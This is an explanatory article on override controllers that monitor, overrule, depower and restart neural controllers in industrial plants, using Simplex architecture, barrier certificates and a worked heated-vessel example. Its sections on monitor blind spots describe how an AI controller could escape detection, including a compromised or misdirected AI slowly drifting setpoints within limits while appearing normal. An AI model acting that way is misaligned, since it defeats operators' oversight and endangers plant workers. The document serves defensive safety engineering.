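# Independent override controllers for AI-based industrial control systems

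## What is an override controller, and where does it sit in a plant?

An override controller is a simple device, separate from the main controller of a piece of industrial equipment, that can overrule the main controller's commands, cut electrical power, and restart the main controller, all without relying on the main controller. Devices with one or two of these abilities have protected factories for decades. All three are worth considering together because some plants now take commands from a neural network, a mathematical function whose many internal numbers a computer has tuned on data. An engineer can read a conventional control program line by line and predict its response to a reading. An engineer can also inspect the numbers inside a neural network, but they reveal little about why a certain reading produces a certain command. A neural controller is any controller whose commands come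 from such a network.

### Sensors, controllers and the separate safety system

In a simple example, a closed vessel holds 120 kg of water and a 100 kW electric heater. The process downstream needs the water at 80 °C, and the vessel must never exceed 110 °C (pressure keeps the water liquid above 100 °C). A sensor in the water sends the temperature to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. The PLC compares the reading with the target, called the setpoint, and sends a command to an actuator, the part that acts on the physical process. Here the actuator is a regulator that sets the heater's power. In most plants it is a valve or a motor.

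Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, divide a PLC into engineering software and a runtime environment. An engineer writes and tests the program in the engineering software, usually on an ordinary Windows computer. The runtime environment executes the program on the controller with dependable timing. Most installed PLCs repeat a scan cycle in which they read the inputs, run the program and write the outputs. Once engineers have commissioned the program, the task stays largely fixed.

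The program for the vessel would probably use PID control, which is widely used in the process industries. A PID controller computes its command from the current gap between the reading and the setpoint, the gap accumulated over time, and the rate at which the gap is changing. Larger plants often add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends new setpoints to the PID controllers. The controllers that keep a plant at its targets make up its basic process control system. In a large plant, this is usually a distributed control system, a network of controllers with screens for the operators.

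*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes functional requirements, which state what a system should do, from safety requirements, which state what must never happen. Keeping the water near 80 °C is a functional requirement, and keeping it below 110 °C is a safety requirement. A safety instrumented system handles the safety requirements with its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Industrial safety standards call for this separation so that one fault does not disable both control and protection. On the vessel, the system would consist of a second thermometer, a small logic unit and a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) in the heater's supply cable. When the second thermometer reaches a preset limit, the contactor opens and cuts the heater's power. Engineers call such an automatic action a trip, and they call the resulting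 condition, here a heater without power, the safe state.

The speed of the process determines how much time any safeguard has to act. Warming one kilogram of water by one degree takes 4,186 joules, so warming the 120 kilograms in the vessel by one degree takes about 502,000 joules. The heater delivers 100,000 joules per second. At full power, the water warms by 100,000 ÷ 502,000, or about 0.2 °C per second, ignoring heat lost through the walls. It climbs from 80 to 110 °C in roughly 150 seconds, so an operator who leaves the screen for three minutes can miss the whole event.

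### Where neural networks enter

*AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) sorts the uses of AI in control into perception, control, and engineering. It helps to split the control category in two, because some networks choose targets for an ordinary controller, while others command the equipment directly.

A perception network turns raw signals into information, such as by inspecting products through a camera or estimating a quantity that no sensor measures. The controller that uses this information may be conventional and still do harm if the information is wrong. A network that chooses targets might move the vessel's setpoint between 75 and 85 °C to save energy and leave the PID loop to control the heating. The PLC can reject a setpoint outside that band. A network with direct control sets the heater power itself, with no PID loop to compensate for its mistakes.

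The remaining use is writing the control program. The two papers by Liu and colleagues, both from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, propose "AI-native" control, in which agents (language models that can run software tools) read a description of the task, write the control application, install it on a suitable computer and revise it when the task changes. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' demonstration, three coloured lights stood in for a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. The agents completed every phase without manual help after the initial prompt. The paper presents this arrangement as the safer choice because a fixed program drives the actuators and the language model only writes it. That is reasonable, since engineers can test a fixed program before it runs, which they can't do with a network's next command. However, the benefit depends on a competent check of the program before it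 runs.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues moved to real hardware, a sorting station with a small robot arm, a conveyor, a camera and two light sensors. Their finished program may still call a neural network while running, for example to recognise an object. Fixed logic then determines when to accept the network's output, how long to wait for it, and what to do if it is late or makes no sense. These rules are sensible safeguards, but in this architecture the agents write them as well as the sorting logic. If the agents misunderstand the task, the same misunderstanding can enter both the sorting logic and the rules meant to catch it. An override controller for such a plant would therefore need rules written independently of those agents. The trials also exposed weaknesses in tracing design decisions, keeping agents to their delegated responsibilities, and verifying physical behaviour.

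### A chemical plant under learned control

The best-documented case of direct control is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two of its valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because neither PID nor advanced process control could hold the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese control-system maker, announced that a reinforcement-learning algorithm had run the column for 35 days from January 17, 2022. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the system after almost a year of trials.

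It is still in routine use. In Control Global's 2026 article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura reports more than four years without model-related problems. Yokogawa, the vendor, sponsored that article, and the other accounts of the column also come from Yokogawa and ENEOS, so the record lacks independent confirmation.

Yokogawa's algorithm may not be a neural network in the strict sense. Its name, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, suggests that it uses kernel methods, which rely on measures of similarity between situations. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related algorithm that does use a kernel approximation. The difference matters little for the design of a safeguard, because the control rule came from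 training in either case, and operators at Yokkaichi found that it sometimes moved the valves in ways they would never have thought of.

ENEOS and Yokogawa gave the algorithm control in stages. It learned on a simulator of the plant, and engineers then compared its choices with past and live operating data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the acceptable ones into the control system by hand, before the algorithm controlled the valves directly. Sakura says "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits constrain it, and the plant kept its existing alarms, shutdown systems and interlocks (rules that block an action unless certain conditions hold). Operators can also stop the AI and return to conventional operation.

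At this column, going back to conventional operation means that a person sets those two valves, because conventional automation never managed them. This works when adjustments come 15 minutes apart, but it would be a poor plan for the heated vessel. It may also work less well over time, since operators who no longer set the valves every day will be less practiced.

Yokogawa has since applied the method at a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025 the company announced that several coordinated agents were directly controlling acid gas removal there (Yokogawa, 2025). The agents work through the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. A detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa made the announcement.

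### Cooling systems

Google's data centres are an earlier example, with more elaborate guards. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a neural network that recommended cooling settings to the operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 a successor was controlling the cooling plant directly in multiple data centres. Every five minutes, the cloud-based software reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the one predicted to use the least energy while satisfying its safety constraints.

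Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks its choice against operator-written limits, and the local control system checks the instruction again against its own limits. Monitoring is continuous, as is communication between the cloud and the site. If the AI breaches a constraint, the system automatically fails over to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and human operators can exit AI control at any time.

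The local check is the most interesting of these for the design of an override controller because it runs at the plant, outside the cloud software, and has its own constraints. The five-minute cycle suits a large cooling plant but few other systems. On the heated vessel, one mistaken command for full power would heat the water past 110 °C by halfway to the next decision.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be predictive control, but does count a later project by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes that project's live experiments at two facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The agent recommends setpoints, and the existing controllers pursue them. When no available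 action is safe, the agent hands control back to the building's standard operating sequence. These were field experiments, so they do not show that the system has been in long-term service. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that operators often cannot compare energy figures across this field directly or expect the same results at their own sites.

More recent building systems control individual valves. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed heating and ventilation controller that sets each valve every five minutes. It learns from the building's own data, updating every night within a built-in safety envelope. The nightly update complicates testing because the network running today differs slightly from the one engineers examined last month. A guard that monitors only the temperature does not have this problem.

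Limits on the network can also loosen over time. Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres and similar plants, describes a thorough set of guards in *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024). They include permitted ranges for every setpoint, a regular "heartbeat" signal that reveals a lost connection, automatic return to local control when sensors drift, and a manual kill switch. Phaidra also expects customers to loosen the initial constraints as they grow comfortable with the system, and Google planned in 2018 to widen its own. Both have a sound commercial reason, since narrow limits reduce energy savings. But the last limit should not be one that people relax after a good run, because the vessel's 110 °C limit stays the same however much they trust the network.

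### CERN's cooling towers

In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues studied a preliminary neural controller for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider, the main particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. They did not intend it for production. Since 2020, the six cooling-tower plants have run on a different, optimised controller, which CERN engineers describe in *Controls Optimization, a cost-effective strategy for energy savings in industrial plants!*

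The network is tiny by current standards, with four hidden layers of eight neurons each. It uses three temperatures to choose a tower's operating mode and fan speed. It is meant to imitate model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step and needs more computing power than a PLC usually has. Hovaldt Højrup (2026), in *A Deep Learning Approach to HVAC Control Systems*, built a similar imitation for ventilation at another CERN facility and cut computation time by a factor of about 460, though only in simulation.

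Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether the cooling-tower network followed rules that any engineer would expect. In ventilation mode, the fan should run at 60% to 100% of full speed. Their tools found temperatures at which the network set the speed outside that range, and a PLC simulator confirmed the fault. The network had so few inputs that the team could also test all 273,921 combinations of readings in 288 seconds, but a few more inputs would make that method impractical.

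These safeguards all apply before deployment. The study includes no device to catch a bad fan speed while the tower is running, and two years later Fink and colleagues still listed runtime monitoring as future work for CERN.

### Three powers, without conditions

An override controller on the heated vessel would sit beside the neural controller. It would have its own thermometer and control the paths through which the neural controller acts.

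The override controller can overrule the neural controller by blocking its command before it reaches the heater and substituting one from a fallback controller, which is simple and well understood, such as a PID loop. It can also cut power to the heater, to the computer that runs the neural controller, or to both, and it can restart that computer from a known starting point. A safety instrumented system can normally only shut equipment down, and it does so regardless of which controller caused the problem. An override controller also acts on the neural controller itself and can keep the process running in the meantime. The safety instrumented system would remain in place as a backup.

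These powers are unconditional if the supervised system cannot veto or delay the action. The override controller does not wait for an acknowledgement or an orderly shutdown routine, and the neural controller cannot write to any setting that would hold the switch closed. The override controller still needs a trigger, which comes from measurements of the plant.

A manual stop button often falls short of this standard even when it works. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff recall that during the first 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. The software allowed them to stop it, but they were understandably unsure whether an unfamiliar valve movement was a mistake or an improvement. On a faster process, the telephone call could have used up all the available time.

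Override controllers draw on several earlier designs. A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that a working program must keep resetting. If the program freezes, the counter runs out and restarts the processor, which the program cannot prevent. But the timer detects only missed resets, so it won't trip if a neural network keeps sending wrong commands on time. Safety instrumented systems fill that gap by measuring the plant instead of the computer, and override controllers take from them the ability to disconnect equipment. The fallback controller has a precedent in the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In that design, a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one.

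A single device with all three powers over a neural controller would combine familiar parts, but it still has no industrial example. None of the plants and papers described above includes one, and none of the companies or research groups involved proposes one. Google's design comes closest on overruling, with its local checks and automatic failover. At Yokkaichi, the plant's older safety systems can shut equipment down, and people decide whether to stop the AI. Neither account mentions restarting the learned controller as a protective measure.

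An override also differs from what people usually mean by switching off an advanced AI model in a data centre. That shutdown is meant to end a computation, and it is complete when the servers stop and no copy runs elsewhere. In a plant, what the equipment does matters more than the computation. When an operator leaves AI control at a Google site, local rules take over the cooling, and the network in the cloud can keep running without affecting it. Stopping the computation without controlling the equipment is more dangerous. Cutting power to the computer that runs the vessel's neural controller does not by itself turn off the heater, which may hold the last setting it received. If that setting was full power, the water still reaches 110 °C in about 150 seconds.

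## How does the monitor decide when to take over?

The monitor is the part of the override controller that reads measurements and decides whether to act. The fallback controller can't save the plant if the monitor acts too late, but if the monitor acts too readily, the plant runs mostly on the fallback controller and gains little from the neural one. The Simplex architecture, mentioned in the previous section, offers the best-developed method for deciding when to take over.

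### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to upgrade control software while a plant keeps running. In one of its anecdotes, a factory's research department had improved a process and demonstrated the result on a pilot plant. The line manager wouldn't install it because the technician who wrote the control program had left, and the last attempt to change the program had stopped production.

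Simplex lets a factory try new control software with a trusted controller as a backup. The new controller may perform better, but nobody has shown that it is safe. The trusted one is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely, and a switching rule determines which of the two drives the plant. Sha developed the idea further in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, describes it as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

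The monitor decides whether to take over based on what happens to the plant. Sha and colleagues constrained the controller's inputs, its outputs and the condition of the plant, but deliberately left out the program's internal workings so that very different programs could be swapped for one another. This approach also suits neural networks, whose behavior is hard to explain from their internal numbers.

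In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) applied the architecture to learned controllers on a one-tenth-scale racing car. They compare it to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene. They also repeat a warning from earlier work that a safe switching rule is easy to write, because it can use the safe controller all the time, but that it is hard to leave the better controller in charge as often as safety allows.

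### The recoverable set

Engineers describe a plant at any moment by its state, a list of numbers such as temperatures, levels and speeds. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls a state admissible if it violates no operating limit. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from that state, can keep every later state admissible. The recoverable set contains all recoverable states.

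Some admissible states are not recoverable, because a plant can keep moving toward a limit after the monitor takes over. Abdi and colleagues show this with a laboratory helicopter, which can be undamaged but descending at such a low position that its motors lack the force to stop it in time. The heated vessel has a milder form of the same problem. Water at 109 °C is within the 110 °C limit, but a heating element that is much hotter than the water keeps releasing heat after the power goes off, and the water may reach 111 °C. A monitor that waited for 110 °C would act too late, so it has to act while the plant is still inside the recoverable set.

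For a plant whose behaviour is roughly linear, engineers can calculate a safe part of that set in advance. Abdi and colleagues give the standard method. Let x be the list of deviations from the target state and u the list of commands. The plant then follows

x' = Ax + Bu

where x' is the rate of change of x, the matrix A describes how the plant moves by itself, and the matrix B describes how the commands push it. The fallback controller uses the law u = Kx, so each command is a fixed weighted sum of the deviations. Substituting this law gives x' = (A + BK)x.

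An optimisation program then finds K together with another matrix, P, such that the quantity V = xᵀPx acts like stored energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling under the fallback law. Its rate of change is

V' = xᵀ[(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)]x

and this must be negative for every x other than zero. The states with xᵀPx < 1 form an ellipsoid around the target (with one variable, just an interval). Because V only falls, a plant that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside for as long as the fallback controller runs it. The optimisation also keeps the whole ellipsoid within the safety limits, so every state in it is recoverable. Some recoverable states usually lie outside the ellipsoid too, and the monitor will sometimes take over earlier than it strictly had to.

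The guarantee holds only if the actuator can deliver the command Kx. The vessel's heater can shut off but cannot cool the water, so a control law is useless wherever it requires negative heating. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a technique that looks for the largest ellipsoid within the permitted range of commands. It also argues that a fallback controller for Simplex must bring the plant back promptly, which stability alone does not ensure.

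A plant that will eventually return to its target may still do damage on the way. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) suggests starting with the fallback controller's region of attraction, which contains every state from which the plant eventually settles at its target, and removing the unsafe states. That alone is not enough, because the remaining set would still include water at 109 °C with a very hot element. That temperature is admissible and the water eventually cools to 80 °C, but it passes 110 °C first.

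Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, a method that also suits plants with distinct modes, such as pump on and pump off. A barrier certificate is a function of the plant's state that is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at the starting states, and never increases under the fallback controller. If the function starts at or below zero, the plant can therefore never become unsafe under that controller.

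The vessel has a simple one. Let T be the water temperature and E the heat, in kilojoules, that the element will still release into the water. Warming the water by one degree takes about 502 kJ, so the function is

B = T + E/502 − 110

With the heater off, each kilojoule that leaves the element raises T by as much as it lowers E/502, so B changes only as heat escapes through the walls, which lowers it. Water at 109 °C is recoverable if the element holds 300 kJ, because B is then about −0.4. If the element holds 1,000 kJ, B is about +1 and no controller can prevent the overshoot. One of Yang and colleagues' examples is a water tank that behaves the same way. Water keeps flowing in while the pump shuts down, so the pump has to be switched off before the level reaches its limit.

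### Looking ahead, and what it costs

A monitor checks the plant at intervals, and the neural controller can do harm between checks. The usual remedy, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the plant could move in one interval, which is its maximum rate of change times the interval's length. For the vessel, checking every second shrinks the set by 0.2 °C. Checking every five minutes, as often as Google's cooling software acts, would shrink it by 60 °C, which is twice the distance between the normal temperature and the limit.

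Designers sometimes skip predicting the next state. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built a monitor for a laboratory pendulum that takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 at the current reading. They acknowledge that one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check, and that a guarantee would require the prediction. They left it out because computing time was limited, their ellipsoid was conservative, and the problem never arose in their experiments. That is a fair choice for a laboratory pendulum, but a vessel that can injure people needs either the prediction or a margin wide enough to keep it recoverable until the next check.

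Reachability analysis makes the prediction rigorous. A simulation follows one possible future, whereas reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the plant could reach within a given time, allowing for sensor error and disturbances up to stated bounds. In Yang and colleagues' design, the monitor reads the state and the proposed command at the start of each interval, then computes the states the plant could pass through during the interval and the states it could end in. The untrusted controller keeps control only if every state along the way is safe and every end state is recoverable. Because the previous check required a recoverable end state, each new check starts from one, and the fallback controller can always take over.

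Abdi and colleagues make the harsher assumption that an attacker may control the untrusted controller, so they compute what could happen under every possible command. Their monitor therefore needs a larger margin. For example, if the neural controller on the vessel proposes 20 kW for the next ten seconds, that power adds 0.4 °C, while the worst possible command, 100 kW, adds 2 °C. The monitor can use the smaller figure only if the override controller passes on exactly the command that it checked.

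Reachability analysis can require a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues explain that many algorithms divide the range of possible states into regions, and the number of regions tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. With ten slices per variable, three variables give 1,000 regions and ten variables give ten billion. The algorithms also overestimate which states the plant can reach, and the error tends to grow as they predict further ahead. If the overestimate is too large, the monitor takes over unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues limit both problems by using reachability analysis only for the next interval and a barrier certificate, computed in advance, for the indefinite future.

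Small computers can do the short-range calculation. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016) reports running it on ARM processors and on AVR microcontrollers, which are simple, low-power chips. Adding this calculation to ones made in advance more than doubled the region in which the researchers could verify safe control of an inverted pendulum with limited motor force.

 

Lübke and Schupp (2021) point out in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* that earlier algorithms of this kind grow more precise the longer they run, while many safety-critical systems need a guaranteed upper bound on computing time. Checking an ellipsoid takes far less computing time. Nesti and colleagues' processor computed xᵀPx in less than 0.4 microseconds.

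Another line of work does more of the proof while the plant is running. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback controller is safe, so even the fallback controller may be a neural network. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes how such designs verify a candidate sequence of commands before using it, and return to a stored safe sequence if the check runs out of time. The same paper notes that conditions computed in advance need very little computation at run time but can be overcautious. For a slow plant such as the vessel, they are still the better choice, because run-time proofs would put complicated software into the one device that is supposed to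 be simple.

### A trip point for the heated vessel

On the vessel, the override controller cuts the heater's power when the thermometer reaches a set temperature. That temperature is 110 °C minus the most by which the peak could exceed the reading, assuming the heater is at full power throughout.

Suppose that 5 seconds pass between the water reaching the trip point and the contactor opening. The thermometer takes most of that time to warm up, and the logic and the contactor take the rest. At 0.2 °C per second, the water gains 1 °C. Suppose also that the hot element holds about 1,000 kJ, or ten seconds' worth of full power. This heat adds another 2 °C after the contactor opens. Finally, the thermometer may read up to 1 °C low. The highest acceptable trip point is therefore

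110 − 1 − 2 − 1 = 106 °C

A real design would probably use a lower trip point, because the calculation assumes perfectly mixed water and a thermometer that has not aged. Lowering it has little downside here. The vessel normally runs at 80 °C, so a trip point of 100 °C would still leave 20 °C for ordinary fluctuations. In a plant that is most profitable near its limit, each extra degree of margin would reduce production, so a more exact calculation of the recoverable set would be worth the effort.

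### What the monitor can watch

Temperature is the obvious measurement for the vessel, and plant measurements like this reveal trouble whatever its cause. A bad command, a cyberattack and a relay stuck closed all show up as warming water. But the monitor detects the trouble only after the plant has begun to respond, and it misses anything that has no sensor, such as a hot spot on the far side of the vessel.

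Checking proposed commands gives earlier warning. The monitor can reject a command outside a fixed range, or use a model to predict its effect. Sha and colleagues suggest comparing the new controller's output with that of a reference controller. The two should agree closely when the plant is far from its target, because any reasonable controller would then push hard in the same direction. On the vessel, a request for more heat at 100 °C is wrong under any strategy. Near the 80 °C target, disagreement is much weaker evidence of a fault, and the neural controller may even have been chosen because it acts differently there. Checking commands also misses downstream failures, such as a regulator that delivers full power when the command is zero.

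Timing is the easiest thing to check. Nesti and colleagues' monitor checks for instability and for a fresh output from the neural network. The timing check catches a crashed or overloaded computer but, like the watchdog timer, misses a wrong command that arrives on time. A heartbeat signal sent by a separate program can also mislead, because that program may keep running after the network has frozen. It is safer to treat the arrival of each new command as the heartbeat.

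The monitor could also use signals from inside the network. Nesti and colleagues leave three such methods for future work: reading the network's internal activations, estimating its uncertainty, and detecting inputs unlike its training data. Google's cooling software already discards actions in which it has low confidence. Such signals might reveal an unfamiliar situation before the network issues a bad command. However, they miss confident mistakes, which Nesti and colleagues note can be caused by small malicious changes to an input. Retraining can also change what the internal numbers mean, so engineers would have to recalibrate the monitor each time.

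The monitor can use these signals together if the extra ones can only add reasons to take over. A late command or high uncertainty in the network's output may justify an early switch to the fallback controller, but timely commands and low uncertainty must never be able to cancel a trip at 106 °C.

### Slow drift within the limits

A neural controller can also reduce safety without crossing any limit. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) describes a compromised AI system that seems to work normally while it gradually moves setpoints, delays maintenance or changes the priority of alarms. Each change looks plausible, but together they use up the plant's safety margin. Koelemij is mainly concerned with deliberate attacks, but an uncompromised controller with a badly chosen objective could produce the same drift.

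The monitor performs fairly well if only the temperature drifts. Suppose the neural controller slowly raises the water to 100 °C. The trip at 106 °C still works, because it depends on the present temperature. But the operators would have 50 seconds, instead of 150, before the water reached 110 °C at full power.

Drift is more dangerous when it changes a quantity that the designers assumed was fixed when they calculated the trip temperature. Suppose the neural controller also sets the amount of water, anywhere between 60 and 120 kg, and over several weeks lowers it to 60 kg to save energy. Every reading stays within its limits. But half the water warms twice as fast, so the 5-second delay now adds 2 °C and the stored heat adds 4 °C. If the thermometer also reads 1 °C low, a trip at 106 °C lets the water reach 113 °C, which exceeds the vessel's limit even though the override controller works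 as designed.

Koelemij's remedy is to keep protective functions outside the AI's authority, so that it cannot change trip settings or bypass a safeguard. That is essential, but it would not have helped in this example, where nobody touched the trip setting. The vessel needs a limit on the combination of temperature and water mass. With m kilograms of water, the highest acceptable trip point is

109 − 360/m °C

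which gives 106 °C for 120 kg and 103 °C for 60 kg. The override controller would need its own measurement of the water level to apply this rule. A fixed trip point of 103 °C is simpler and covers the whole permitted range.

Rate limits are another possible defense, though they work better against sudden changes than slow ones. A rule that the setpoint may move by at most 1 °C per hour still allows a change of 24 °C in a day. To stop drift, the rule also has to cap the total change from a baseline that a person has approved. The monitor could also track the remaining margin directly by computing how long the water would take to reach 110 °C at full power. A full vessel at 80 °C would take 150 seconds. Warming it to 100 °C cuts this to 50 seconds, and halving the water at 80 °C cuts it to 75 seconds, so a single alarm at 100 seconds would catch drift in either temperature or water level.

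### When the sensors are wrong

All of these rules depend on true measurements. Abdi and colleagues assume that an attacker has no physical access to the sensors, and they state that their guarantee fails if someone jams the sensors. Yang and colleagues likewise assume reliable hardware. Koelemij adds that data can be authentic and still be too old for the decision.

The monitor can catch some bad readings by comparing them with what the vessel can physically do. The water warms by at most 0.2 °C per second, so a reading that jumps 5 °C in one second must be wrong. If the heater has run at full power for a minute, the water should be about 12 °C warmer, so an unchanged reading suggests a stuck thermometer. The monitor should also reject readings that are out of range or out of date. Because switching the heater off is safe on this vessel, the monitor can trip whenever a check fails.

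A thermometer that always reads 5 °C low would pass all of these checks, and the water would be at 111 °C when the reading reached 106 °C. Only a comparison with another thermometer would reveal the error, which is one reason to give the override controller separate sensors. The 1 °C allowance in the trip calculation is therefore valid only if the thermometer is kept calibrated.

### Handing control back

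After a takeover, the monitor needs a rule for returning control to the neural controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the fallback controller stays in charge forever. This is safe, but after one brief disturbance the neural controller would never be used again. Their design adds a rule for switching back and retrains the network after it proposes an unsafe action.

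If the override controller on the vessel took over at 106 °C and returned control just below that temperature, a reading that flickered between 105.9 and 106.1 °C could switch control back and forth every second. Hysteresis prevents this by setting the return threshold well below the takeover threshold. Nesti and colleagues' monitor takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1, a value they chose by experiment. Because xᵀPx grows with the square of the deviation, 0.1 corresponds to about a third of the distance from the target to the edge of the ellipsoid. The same proportion on the vessel would put the return threshold near 88 °C.

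A minimum waiting time, or dwell time, gives further protection. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* explains that switching too quickly between two controllers can make a plant unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. The monitor therefore waits until the plant has settled under the fallback controller.

Neither rule deals with a neural controller that has a lasting fault. Suppose it commands full power whenever it has control. From 88 °C, the water would reach the trip point in about 90 seconds. If the vessel loses 5 kW through its walls, cooling down would take about half an hour, and then the cycle would start again. The water would stay below 110 °C, but it would rarely be at the 80 °C the process needs, and each cycle would be another demand on the contactor. A sensible rule would count takeovers and leave the fallback controller in charge after two or three, until an engineer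 has found the cause.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the pendulum paper, also describes a rover whose monitor lowers the speed limit as an obstacle gets closer. The limits lift automatically once the way is clear. If the rover comes so close that the monitor stops it, a human operator must acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again. The vessel could likewise return control to the AI automatically after an early switch to the fallback controller, but require a person's approval after a trip.

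## How does it overrule the AI and remove power?

Once the monitor triggers it, the override controller can intervene at four points between the neural network and the water. Intervening at each point stops something different, although people tend to call all four interventions "switching off the AI".

| Action | What it stops | What keeps running | Result on the heated vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
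| Replace the command | The neural controller's influence on the heater | The network, the heater and the process | The fallback controller holds the water near 80 °C |
| Block the command | New commands to the heater's regulator | The network, and possibly the heater | Depends on how the regulator's input behaves without commands |
| Cut power to the actuator | The heater | The network, whose commands no longer have any effect | The water slowly cools |
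| Cut power to the computer | The network | Possibly the heater | Depends on how the regulator's input behaves without commands |

Of the three actions, only replacing the command keeps the process supplied with hot water. Cutting the heater's power is the only one that stops the heating regardless of what the regulator does. If the vessel loses 5 kW through its walls, the water cools by about 0.6 °C per minute once the heater is off, so production suffers within about ten minutes. A sensible override controller therefore replaces the command first and cuts the heater's power if the temperature keeps rising. It cuts power to the computer mainly to restart it.

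### Why the heater can run without its computer

The computer sends numerical commands to an output module, which turns each one into an electrical signal that the heater's regulator follows. When commands stop arriving, the module's settings determine what signal it sends.

Rockwell Automation's *Configure output states on a analog output module* describes how engineers can set a channel either to hold its last value during a fault or to move to a value they have chosen. Manufacturers differ on the default. AutomationDirect's *PAL-S05(4-Channel Analog Output Module)* describes a module that, by default, holds the last value when it loses its connection. In Rockwell Automation's *Fault/Idle Action Tab*, which covers a different product line, the default is zero. Two plants with the same AI computer and the same heater could therefore respond in opposite ways to the same power cut.

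Holding the last value makes sense during a brief network interruption, because a valve that closed whenever a cable came loose would cause other problems. On the vessel, the danger depends on the heater's power when it freezes. At a steady 80 °C, the heater needs only 5 kW to replace the lost heat, so freezing it there does no harm. If it froze at 40 kW, the water would go from 80 to 110 °C in about seven minutes. An engineer who tested the power cut only during steady operation would miss this hazard.

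A fault value of zero helps only if the module detects a fault. In many plants, a PLC sits between the AI computer and the output module. When the AI computer loses power, the PLC's connection to the module still works, so the module keeps sending the last value it received from the PLC. The PLC's program has to detect that the AI's commands are out of date. An override controller that cuts the computer's power should therefore take control of the heater away from the computer first.

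### Choosing or adjusting the command

To replace a command, the override controller needs a selector, a switch with two inputs and one output. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed a supervised neural autopilot built around a selector. In their hypothetical flight test, a neural network would steer a test aircraft into formation with another aircraft while a safety pilot sat on board. The pilot supplies control signals throughout, in parallel with the network, so the selector always has a second signal ready. If the selector develops a fault or stops receiving signals from the automated side, it switches to the pilot's signals.

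On the vessel, the selector could be a changeover relay. Current in its coil connects the neural controller to the regulator, and a spring switches the connection to the fallback controller when the current stops, so the fallback controller also takes over if the override controller loses power. The fallback controller has to run continuously to be ready. If it is a PID loop, the error it accumulates over hours without control could cause a sudden burst of heat when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the idle loop track the heater's actual power.

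Hobbs and colleagues also planned a filter, which adjusts the network's command instead of discarding it. The filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed:

minimise (u − u_AI)² subject to h' + αh ≥ 0

Here u_AI is the proposed command, u is the command the filter sends, and h is the distance to the safety boundary. α determines how quickly the plant may approach the boundary. The condition permits almost any command when the plant is far from the boundary, but forbids any further approach once h reaches zero.

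Suppose the vessel's filter should keep the water below 100 °C, which leaves some room before the trip at 106 °C. Then h = 100 − T, and heating at u kilowatts reduces h by u/502 degrees per second. With α = 0.01 per second, and ignoring heat loss, the condition becomes

u ≤ 5 × (100 − T) kW

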